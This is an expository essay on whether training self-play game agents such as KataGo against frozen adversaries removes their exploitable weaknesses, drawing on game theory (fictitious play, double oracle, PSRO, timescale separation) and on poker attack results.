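# Whether adversarial training against a frozen victim removes the weaknesses of self-play game agents

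## Zero-sum games, self-play and the frozen victim

In self-play, a game-playing program learns by playing against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games as fields where this method has led to play beyond human expertise. Yet some of these programs can be beaten reliably by an opponent trained only to beat that particular program, sometimes with play so poor that an amateur would punish it. The usual repair is to train the program against that opponent until it stops losing, but it is unclear whether this removes the weakness or only teaches the program to counter one attack.

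The program under attack is the *victim*, and the opponent that trains to beat it by legal moves is the *adversary*.

### Payoffs, best responses and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Go and chess are zero-sum if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A *strategy* specifies what a player does in every possible situation, either as a single move or as fixed probabilities for choosing among several. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train programs by trial and reward, call a strategy a *policy*.

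Let $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's average payoff when the players use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The game is zero-sum, so player 2's average payoff is $v_2 = -v_1$. A *best response* to a strategy is one that earns the highest average payoff against it, assuming the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone.

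In zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least $v^*$, the *value* of the game, against every opponent. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents an algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls this "perfect defence". Averaged over both seats, the strategy does not lose to anyone, though it may win less than it could against a weak opponent.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall of player $i$ as

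$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)),$$

where $b(\pi_i)$ is a best response to $\pi_i$. For an agent that plays both seats one takes the average of the two shortfalls. The game's values for the two players cancel, since $v_1^* = -v_2^*$, and what remains is the average winnings of a perfect exploiter:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\pi_1'} v_1(\pi_1',\pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} v_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')\right].$$

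Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has value 0. Suppose a player picks rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter on average, so the player's exploitability is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A player who always picks rock has exploitability 1, the maximum, and one who picks all three with equal probability has exploitability 0.

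Nobody can compute an exact best response for Go, because that requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games, and Timbers and colleagues put Go at roughly 10<sup>170</sup> decision points. Researchers instead train an adversary and treat its success as a lower bound on how well the exact best response would do.

Rock-paper-scissors also shows how an agent can be both strong and easy to exploit. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no ranking of the three predicts who wins. A game with such a cycle is *non-transitive*, and ratings based on its match results can mislead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found such a cycle in Go. Their adversary beats the superhuman program KataGo, which beats human professionals, but most amateurs beat the adversary.

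### Why self-play ought to produce robust agents

KataGo is a typical self-play program. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before every move, a tree search uses both to look ahead. The number of positions it examines is called the number of *visits*, and more visits mean stronger play. KataGo plays many games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates of winning come closer to the actual results. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so each round of training tends to improve the network's play. Because the opponent is the same network, it improves at the same pace.

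Some self-play systems train an agent against a mix of opponents. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, spent 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against older versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and can forget how to handle anything else. Other systems train the agents in turns. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as common practice to freeze one agent while the other adapts to it, and to swap them periodically. Self-play can therefore include freezing one side, and it already carries the risk that an agent fits itself too closely to a single opponent.

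We might expect self-play to produce robust agents because every opponent in training is trying to win. If the agent has a weakness, the copy it plays against earns reward by exploiting it, and the agent then earns reward by fixing it. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) say that zero-sum self-play naturally leads agents to find and fix flaws. They contrast this with cooperative games, where self-play avoids a partner's weaknesses because exposing them lowers both players' reward. Wang and colleagues add that self-play tends to find the easy exploits during training, and that idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

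But the copy on the other side has the same blind spots. If the network misjudges some type of position, it misjudges that position as attacker too, and nothing in particular leads it to steer the game there. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave training stuck in a local equilibrium, where small changes help neither side but a large one might. This is a conjecture, which they reached by elimination after experiments ruled out one type of neural network as the cause.

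### The repair loop

An adversary does not share the victim's habits and has no need to play well in general. Its reward comes from beating one opponent. The repair puts such an adversary to work as a sparring partner:

1. Freeze the victim. Its parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, stop changing.
2. Train an adversary against the frozen victim. Only the adversary learns.
3. Freeze the adversary once it wins often enough or the compute budget runs out.
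4. Train the victim against the frozen adversary. Only the victim learns.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated victim, and train an adversary against it again.

The phrase "against a frozen victim" thus describes the attack in steps 1 and 2. The victim improves only in step 4, when the adversary is frozen instead.

Tseng and colleagues ran the full loop of attack and repair on KataGo. In the attack step, they trained the adversary only on data from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues had introduced this procedure as *victim-play*. In the repair step, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary to learn the defence, and the rest against itself to keep its general skill. They stopped each repair when the victim's win rate levelled off.

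Other versions shorten the loop. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues worked with simulated robots, repairing their victim once and then attacking it again. They compared a victim that trained only against the adversary with one that faced either the adversary or an ordinary opponent, chosen at random. KataGo's public training starts a small share of its self-play games from positions like those the attack produces, without using a live adversary.

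The term "adversarial training" also varies in meaning. Lauffer and colleagues use it for a set-up in which the victim learns while the adversary attacks. Neither side is frozen in that set-up, so the reasoning below does not apply to it.

### With the victim fixed, the attack is a one-player problem

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a two-player Markov game, meaning one that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the players' actions. In state $s$ the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$. The function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $R_\alpha$ gives the adversary's reward. Once the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ stays fixed, the adversary faces a game with one player, whose transition and reward functions already contain the victim:

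$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha) = T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s') = R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The last expression means that the victim's action is a random draw from its fixed policy. From the adversary's side the victim is now like a die whose odds depend on the position. Averaging over its throws gives ordinary transition probabilities:

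$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu).$$

Freezing the victim turns the game into a *Markov decision process*, the standard problem of reinforcement learning, in which the adversary chooses actions to maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R_\alpha$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. This problem has a definite optimum, which is in effect the best response to the victim when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the reward is for winning. The environment also stays fixed, so what the adversary learns in its first thousand games is still true in the millionth. An attacker can run an off-the-shelf algorithm, as Gleave and colleagues did, and needs only to play against the victim and observe what happens, without any access to the victim's network.

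In Go, freezing the victim also makes it easier for the attacker to predict the victim's moves. An ordinary self-play program predicts its opponent's replies from its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is itself. Wang and colleagues' adversary instead queries the victim's network during its search, so it can plan around moves that this victim is likely to make. This requires what they call gray-box access, meaning that the attacker can run the network on any position but cannot read its parameters. If the victim kept learning, the attacker would need a new copy after every update.

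Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen but incorrect when all the agents are learning at once. In the second case, each agent's environment changes during training, partly in response to its own learning.

A frozen victim's parameters are fixed, but it can respond differently to the same position at different times. Most of the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked, for example, had networks with a memory of the current match. The reduction still holds if the contents of that memory count as part of the state $s$, even though the adversary cannot see them. But if the victim updates its parameters between matches, the adversary's next match takes place in a different environment.

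The same algebra applies to the repair. Step 4 freezes the adversary, so the victim also faces a one-player problem, and the solution is a best response to that particular adversary. The victim gets no reward for withstanding attacks it never meets. Mixing in self-play games, as Tseng and colleagues did, preserves general skill, but it only adds back the same opponent that had failed to expose the weakness.

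### The deployment argument for a fixed victim

Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic, even if one that cannot learn may seem an unfairly easy target. They write that standard practice in safety-critical systems, such as autonomous vehicles, is to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source Go program can practise against a fixed victim for as long as they like.

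This seems right, but it justifies the attack only as a test of a finished product. It does not show that freezing one side at a time is a good way to *train* a product, since developers don't have to freeze anything during development. The argument also rests on a practice that developers could change. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that would update the victim while an adversary is trying to learn an exploit, and a result against a static copy is weak evidence of how such a victim would fare.

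### What it means for the repair to work

People who report that a repair worked may mean that the victim no longer loses to the same adversary, that it withstands a retrained one, or that it is unexploitable.

A match against the same adversary, kept frozen, shows whether the victim still loses to it. The match takes little compute, but the victim has just trained against that adversary, so a good score confirms little more than that the training converged.

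To test a repaired victim against a retrained adversary, researchers freeze the victim and run the attack again. Both Gleave and colleagues, with robots, and Tseng and colleagues, in Go, found victims that beat the old adversary but lost to a retrained one. Training that continues from the old adversary's parameters will probably search for variants of the old strategy, so Tseng and colleagues started some of their attacks from an early, less specialised version to find different ones. A win for the new adversary shows that the victim has a weakness, but a loss doesn't show that the victim is robust, because the adversary's training may have got stuck.

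A claim that an agent is unexploitable covers every legal strategy, including those that no one has trained. In Go, a successful attack can refute this claim, but no experiment can establish it. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in so complex a game. Whether a Go program is exploitable is thus hardly worth asking, and measuring its exploitability can be uninformative too. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. The two programs differ in how hard the exploit is to find.

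Tseng and colleagues therefore treat robustness as a matter of degree. They ask how much compute it takes to train an adversary that wins, and whether the victim can defeat the attack by searching longer before each move. They also ask whether an adversary can make the victim commit game-losing blunders that a human would not.

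## What game theory says about training against a frozen opponent

In the repair loop, the adversary and the victim take turns learning a best response to a frozen opponent. Game theorists call this *alternating best response*. The loop may never settle to a point where neither side changes on its turn. If it does, and both sides have found true best responses, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium and the victim is unexploitable.

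### The loop in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Paper wins half the games against it and loses a fifth, for an average score of 0.3. Rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The best response is paper, and the victim's exploitability is 0.3.

If we now freeze the adversary on paper and train the victim against it, a fully trained victim will play only scissors, which wins every game. The victim used to lose 0.3 a game to this adversary and now wins 1. But a retrained adversary will play rock and win every game, so the victim's exploitability has risen from 0.3 to 1.

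Further rounds don't help, because each new victim beats the last adversary every time but loses every game to the next one. When the victim answers rock with paper, the adversary learns to play scissors. The victim then switches to rock, the adversary goes back to paper, and the victim goes back to scissors.

The loop works in games without such cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) calls a game *monotonic* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In a monotonic game, a strategy that beats the latest opponent also beats everything that opponent had beaten. The loop therefore can't return to an old strategy, and in a finite game it must eventually reach one that nothing beats.

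Training against one frozen opponent after another can fail even when a game has a single safe move. Suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that draws with everything. A player who always chooses it has exploitability 0, but the training loop never finds it, because scissors earns 1 against frozen paper and the safe move earns 0. Go has no hidden information, so it also has an unexploitable strategy that never randomises, but training against a series of frozen opponents won't necessarily find it.

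Mixing in self-play reduces the problem. Tseng and colleagues gave their victim only 18% of its games against the adversary. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors victim plays 18% of its games against frozen paper and 82% against its current self. Training can settle only where no move does better than another against this combined opposition, so the opposition must play the three moves equally often. The victim then plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of about 0.41, 0.19 and 0.41, and rock beats it by an average of 0.22 a game. In general, if a share $p$ of the games (up to one third) is against the frozen adversary, the exploitability at the point where training settles is $p/(1-p)$.

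That is much better than 1, but self-play alone would settle at 0. The comparison understates the benefit of adversary games a little, because this victim has no blind spots that keep self-play from finding its weakness. Still, it shows that a frozen adversary pulls the victim away from equilibrium even when fewer than half the games are against that adversary.

### Fictitious play

One solution is to keep training against old opponents. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player best-responds to the average of the other's past play. A training team would save every past adversary and victim, train the victim against randomly chosen past adversaries, and train each new adversary against randomly chosen past victims.

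Suppose both players start with rock and keep their current move when two moves score equally well. They then play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The runs get longer, but each one changes the overall proportions less. The average strategy's exploitability is 0.5 after 4 rounds, 0.3 after 10, and 7/64, or about 0.11, after 64, when the players have each played rock 28 times, paper 15 times and scissors 21 times. It falls roughly as $0.82/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so reaching 0.01 takes about 6,700 rounds.

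The guarantee covers only the average strategy. In every round the current strategy is still a single move with exploitability 1. To benefit from fictitious play, a developer would have to release all the past victims and draw one at random for each game. The guarantee does not cover the latest victim alone, which is what a developer would naturally release as a Go program.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. Even for zero-sum games, Robinson's proof allows very slow convergence. If one player has $m$ strategies and the other has $n$, it bounds the distance from equilibrium after $t$ rounds only by a multiple of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$.

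Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the strong form of this conjecture, but its example relied on breaking ties in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) avoids this limitation with a game of ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the rate is $t^{-1/3}$.

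Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that the rate can be as slow as $t^{-1/k}$ for any whole number $k$ of at least 2, in a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ strategies per player. With 20 strategies the rate can be $t^{-1/4}$, so halving the exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds. With 76 strategies it can be $t^{-1/8}$, and halving takes 256 times as many. They built these games to be hard, starting from rock-paper-scissors and adding strategies in layers. Nobody knows whether Go resembles them, but we can't assume that a few rounds of averaging will be enough.

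### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, including those that have become irrelevant. The *double oracle* algorithm weights them more cleverly. It keeps a pool of strategies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only strategies from their pools.
2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, searching the full game.
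3. Add these best responses to the pools. Stop if neither gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both pools start with only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pools, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response is scissors. Once all three are in the pools, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, no response gains anything against it, and the algorithm stops. Exploitability is 1 with the first pools, 1 with the second and 0 with the third, so a developer who stopped one step early would not have reduced it at all.

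Double oracle always ends. As long as the current mixture is not an equilibrium, at least one player has a best response that is not yet in the pool, and the pools can't grow forever because there are finitely many strategies that don't randomise. The algorithm may still have to add every one of these strategies before it stops, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that this can also happen in games with a simple solution. In one of their games, both players pick a number, and the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number available. But if the highest number in the pool is 7, the best response is never more than 8, because anything higher would win by more than one and score only 1. Double oracle therefore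 raises the highest number in its pool by only one at a time.

If the players spell out their numbers in binary, 40 binary choices per player give about a trillion possible numbers. Zhang and Sandholm proved that, from random starting strategies, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to how many numbers are available, even though the description of the game grows only with the number of binary digits. Cycles don't cause the delay, because bigger numbers always beat smaller ones. A sequence of best responses can be slow because each response only has to beat the opponent it was chosen against.

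These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm also report that tens or hundreds of rounds have produced strong play in practice, even in very large games.

### When the best responses are learned

Nobody can run either method exactly on Go, since both need exact best responses. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses reinforcement learning to approximate them. In its algorithm, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), every strategy in the pool is a trained policy. Each round, a new policy for each player trains against frozen opponents drawn at random from a mixture of the other player's pool. The new policies then play against the pool to fill in a table of average payoffs, and a solver uses the table to compute the next mixture.

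The mixture of opponents determines which algorithm PSRO becomes. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives alternating best response, which is the repair loop. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table give double oracle. All three freeze the opponents while the new policy trains, so freezing alone can't explain why the repair loop cycles. It cycles because each new policy trains only against the latest opponent.

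*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) states that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium of PSRO's table approaches an equilibrium of the full game as the pools grow, provided that new policies keep being added for each player. According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), this guarantee does not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. Even among these games, it is of little use for one as large as Go, because the supply of new policies is practically endless and training has to stop long before the limit.

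A second problem is that reinforcement learning can miss the true best response by an unknown margin. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a high-quality best response, especially in complex tasks. If training always came within a known margin $e$ of the true best response, then once the new policies stopped gaining against the mixture, we would know that no opponent could gain more than $e$ against it.

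Suppose the pool in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper, so the current solution is to play paper, and the next round of training fails to discover scissors. The new policy gains nothing, so the algorithm stops with a victim that looks unexploitable but loses every game to scissors, an exploitability of 1. In Go, the equivalent of scissors might be a long, strange plan that gets no reward until the very end, which a learner is likely to miss.

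The size of the pool is a third difficulty. With 100 policies per player, the table has 10,000 match-ups to estimate, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that simulating these games takes more computation than any other part of the method. Lanctot and colleagues also note that a policy trained against equilibrium opponents learns nothing about parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. An adversary can steer the game into those parts. As a partial remedy, Lanctot and colleagues give every policy in the pool at least a small probability in the mixture.

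### A robust classifier that alternating training misses

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that a simple kind of classifier can go in circles during adversarial training, as players can in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary alters the classifier's inputs instead of making moves in a game, but the training alternates between attack and repair in the same way.

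Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and a list of numerical features $x_i$. The average of feature $i$ is $y\mu_i$, so it leans one way for positive examples and equally far the other way for negative ones. Given the label, the features are independent. The classifier chooses weights $w$ and predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. The adversary may shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and the two sides play a zero-sum game over the loss

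$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\right)\right] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the adversary's shift. The first term penalises predictions that are wrong or only barely right, and the second penalises large weights. A feature is *non-robust* if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average.

Suppose a feature averages $\mu = 0.01$ on positive examples and an attack can shift it by up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the best attack lowers that average to −0.01, so a classifier trained on the attacked data gives it a negative weight. The best attack on the new classifier raises the average from 0.01 to 0.03, and the next classifier goes back to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that a non-zero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its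 sign from one round to the next.

The weights might still converge by shrinking to zero. They ruled this out for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weakly informative ones. If $\varepsilon$ is more than twice the average of each weak feature, the variances are bounded, and both $\lambda$ and the number of weak features are large enough, the classifier keeps relying on the weak features and never converges.

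Yet the game has equilibria, and all of them share the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. In one of them, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, so that the feature carries no signal. Alternating training never produces that attack, because shifting by the full allowed amount always does more damage to the current classifier. Training the victim against the strongest current attack therefore works poorly, as it did when the victim that overplayed rock was trained against paper.

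Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with a method that puts the formula for the worst attack into the loss, so that the attack changes along with the weights. They used simulated data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training classified all clean examples correctly but misclassified all of them under attack. The other method scored about 70% with and without the attack, which is the most that the robust feature allows.

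A similar gap appeared when a linear classifier had to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, about 80% of its predictions withstood the attack under the direct method and about 20% under alternating training. Alternating training produced a less robust classifier the more the classifier trained against each frozen attack. With one training step per round, the two methods did about equally well. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10%, and a third by almost 20%.

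The proof assumes a linear classifier and exact best responses on both sides, and neither assumption holds for a deep network. But the last result suggests that inexact responses can be an advantage, at least on the victim's side.

### Small victim steps against a fully trained attacker

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a defence backed by a proof. In its method, *timescale separation*, the attacker trains to a full best response against the current victim. The victim then takes one small step in the direction that most improves its score against that attacker, and the attacker starts training again.

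The victim should maximise its worst-case score, $\min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$, where $V$ is its average score when it plays $\pi_\nu$ and the attacker plays $\pi_\alpha$. This minimum has no known formula, but once the attacker has found it, changing the victim's policy in the direction that most improves its score against this attacker usually also improves its worst-case score, as long as the change is small. If the policy changes a lot, another attack becomes the worst one and the direction is out of date.

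The original rock-paper-scissors victim, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows the difference. Let each step against paper move 0.05 of probability from rock to scissors:

| Steps against paper | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | paper |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | paper |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | paper |
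| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | rock |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | rock |
| many | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | rock |

The victim becomes more robust over the first three steps and less robust with every later step, although its score against the frozen paper player keeps rising. With timescale separation, the attacker switches to rock after the third step. The victim then moves toward paper and stays near the equilibrium, with an exploitability of about 0.05. Smaller steps bring it closer. Tseng and colleagues stopped each repair when the victim's win rate levelled off. In rock-paper-scissors without any self-play games, that rule would let training continue until the victim reached the bottom row.

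Liu and colleagues also ran rock-paper-scissors, comparing five training methods. Alternating and simultaneous best responses failed to reach low exploitability, as did two methods in which both players took small steps at the same speed, so letting both sides learn together is not enough on its own. Only the method in which the victim took small steps against a full best response came close to zero exploitability.

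Their theorem concerns $\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu)$, the victim's average loss to the worst attacker. For any chosen accuracy $\delta$, the victims $\pi_\nu^1, \dots, \pi_\nu^T$ that training produces satisfy

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t) \;\le\; \min_{\pi_\nu}\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) + \delta,$$

where the number of steps $T$ is $1/\delta^2$ times a polynomial in the number of states, the numbers of actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a quantity called the mismatch coefficient. As in fictitious play, the guarantee is about an average, so the algorithm outputs one of its past victims at random. Liu and colleagues write that known techniques would extend it to the final victim.

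The proof assumes exact gradients and a victim whose policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across states. The bound also grows with the number of states, so it is no practical help in a game as large as Go.

The theorem also requires a finite mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play reaches each state under a best response with how often games start there. Every ordinary game of Go starts from an empty board, so the coefficient is infinite. Starting training games from many different positions could make it finite, which gives some theoretical support to KataGo's practice of starting some games from positions that attacks produce.

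Running a full attack for every small victim step also takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a less demanding version in which both sides take small steps but the attacker's are much larger. For accuracy $\delta$, the victim's step size is proportional to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's to $\delta^4$. At $\delta = 0.1$, leaving constants aside, the victim's steps are 10,000 times smaller than the attacker's. They also tested the approach in a small poker game and on simulated sumo robots, with much less extreme ratios.

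### Does skill make a game transitive?

All these remedies matter less if strong players rarely form cycles, as Czarnecki and colleagues argue is the case in games such as Go and chess. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of non-transitivity. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. If a superhuman program is near perfect play, almost any opponent that beats it should be better overall, and training against that opponent should make the program better overall too.

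Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle is extremely wide. Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to signal a number identifying its strategy, reads the other's number, looks up in a fixed table who is supposed to win, and plays accordingly. No sensible player behaves like this, and the researchers place such strategies well below skilled play.

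The narrowing near the tip is a hypothesis, which they supported with experiments. For each of several games, they sampled about 1,000 agents, mostly standard search programs with varied search depths and random seeds, and grouped them by skill. The groups were largest in the middle of the skill range. For Go, they used a 3×3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform, with the most non-transitivity at middle skill levels.

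Suppose strategies fall into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that training against a fixed-size pool of past opponents converges in this case, provided the pool is at least as large as the largest layer that training still has to pass through. Near the tip the layers are small, so a few opponents would be enough.

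The cycle that Wang and colleagues found among KataGo, its adversary and amateur players is hard to reconcile with the layered model. All three would have to belong to the same layer, which would then stretch from amateur to superhuman play. It would not be feasible to build a pool of opponents large enough to cover that layer.

A defender of the hypothesis has two fair replies. First, Czarnecki and colleagues also use a looser model than the layered one. It requires only that a stronger group do at least as well as a weaker group when each plays its best mixture, so a strategy in the weaker group can still beat one in the stronger group. Second, KataGo may not be near the tip. The tip consists of strategies that nothing beats, and a high rating shows only that a program beats the opponents it usually meets. But under either reply, the hypothesis predicts little about the programs that people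 can actually build.

The supporting evidence also does little to answer the objection, because neither the search programs nor the xiangqi players were trained to beat one particular opponent. The samples would contain few adversaries even if the game had many. Czarnecki and colleagues partly anticipated this, warning that a learning algorithm told to beat certain opponents may do so with a weak, highly exploitable strategy. They cite exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, and conclude that non-transitivity may be a much bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people. A game can look almost transitive among ordinary players and still contain cycles that an optimiser will find if it has a frozen target and enough games.

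## How well an attack on a frozen victim measures its weakness

A repaired victim that beats a retrained adversary may still have a weakness, because the adversary plays only one of the legal strategies available to an opponent. If $\hat\pi$ is the strategy it learned and $\pi_\nu$ is the frozen victim's, then

$$v(\hat\pi,\pi_\nu) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} v(\pi',\pi_\nu),$$

where $v$ is the attacker's average payoff over both seats. The right-hand side is the victim's exploitability. The experiment measures only the left-hand side, and it gives no indication of how large the gap is.

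Sometimes this lower bound is useless. An attacker can break even over both seats by using a copy of the victim, so exploitability is never below zero. In Go, breaking even means winning half the games. An adversary that wins 30% of its games therefore gives a weaker bound than an attacker could get from a copy of the victim without any training. The adversary's wins may still be alarming if it plays so badly that it should never win.

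### Local best response in poker

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, few enough to compute an exact best response. The no-limit form, where players can bet any amount they have, has more than 10<sup>160</sup>. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, an attacker for the no-limit form that needs no training.

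The attacker keeps track of how likely the victim is to hold each possible pair of private cards. Whenever the victim acts, the attacker looks up how probable that action would have been with each pair, multiplies the old probabilities by these numbers and rescales them to sum to one. It then gives each possible raise $a$ the score

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\right],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is the cost of calling, $f$ is the chance that the victim folds, and $w$ is the chance of having the better hand if it doesn't. It scores calling in a similar way, picks the action with the highest score, and folds if no score is positive. The formula assumes that nobody bets again after this move, which makes the attacker cheap to run but short-sighted.

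Lisý and Bowling ran it against bots from an annual computer poker competition and against a bot of a different design. The table gives the attacker's winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets). When the attacker may bet only in the last two of the four betting rounds, it checks or calls in the first two.

| Actions the attacker may use | Rounds | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card bot |
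|---|---|---|---|---|
| fold, call | all | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | last two | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| fold, call, 56 bet sizes | all | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| fold, call, 56 bet sizes | last two | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The full-card bot distinguishes every possible hand but plans for only four actions. An attacker using the same four actions lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response limited to those actions wins 90. The bot loses at least 2,403 per hand to an attacker with more bet sizes, a weakness the four-action attack did not reveal.

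Results against Slumbot vary just as much. With 56 bet sizes, the attacker wins about five times as much when it is barred from betting in the first two rounds. An exact best responder could never gain from the ban, because it could already choose not to bet. The short-sighted attacker gains because it otherwise bets too early and makes the victim fold before the pot has grown. The attacker also wins slightly less from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes than with two, so giving an imperfect attacker more options can weaken the test.

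Despite these flaws, the attacks revealed serious weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling concluded with 97.5% confidence that every competition bot they tested loses more than 3,180 per hand to the opponent that best exploits it, while a bot that folded every hand would lose 750. In matches between the top three bots of the 2016 competition, every margin was below 24 per hand.

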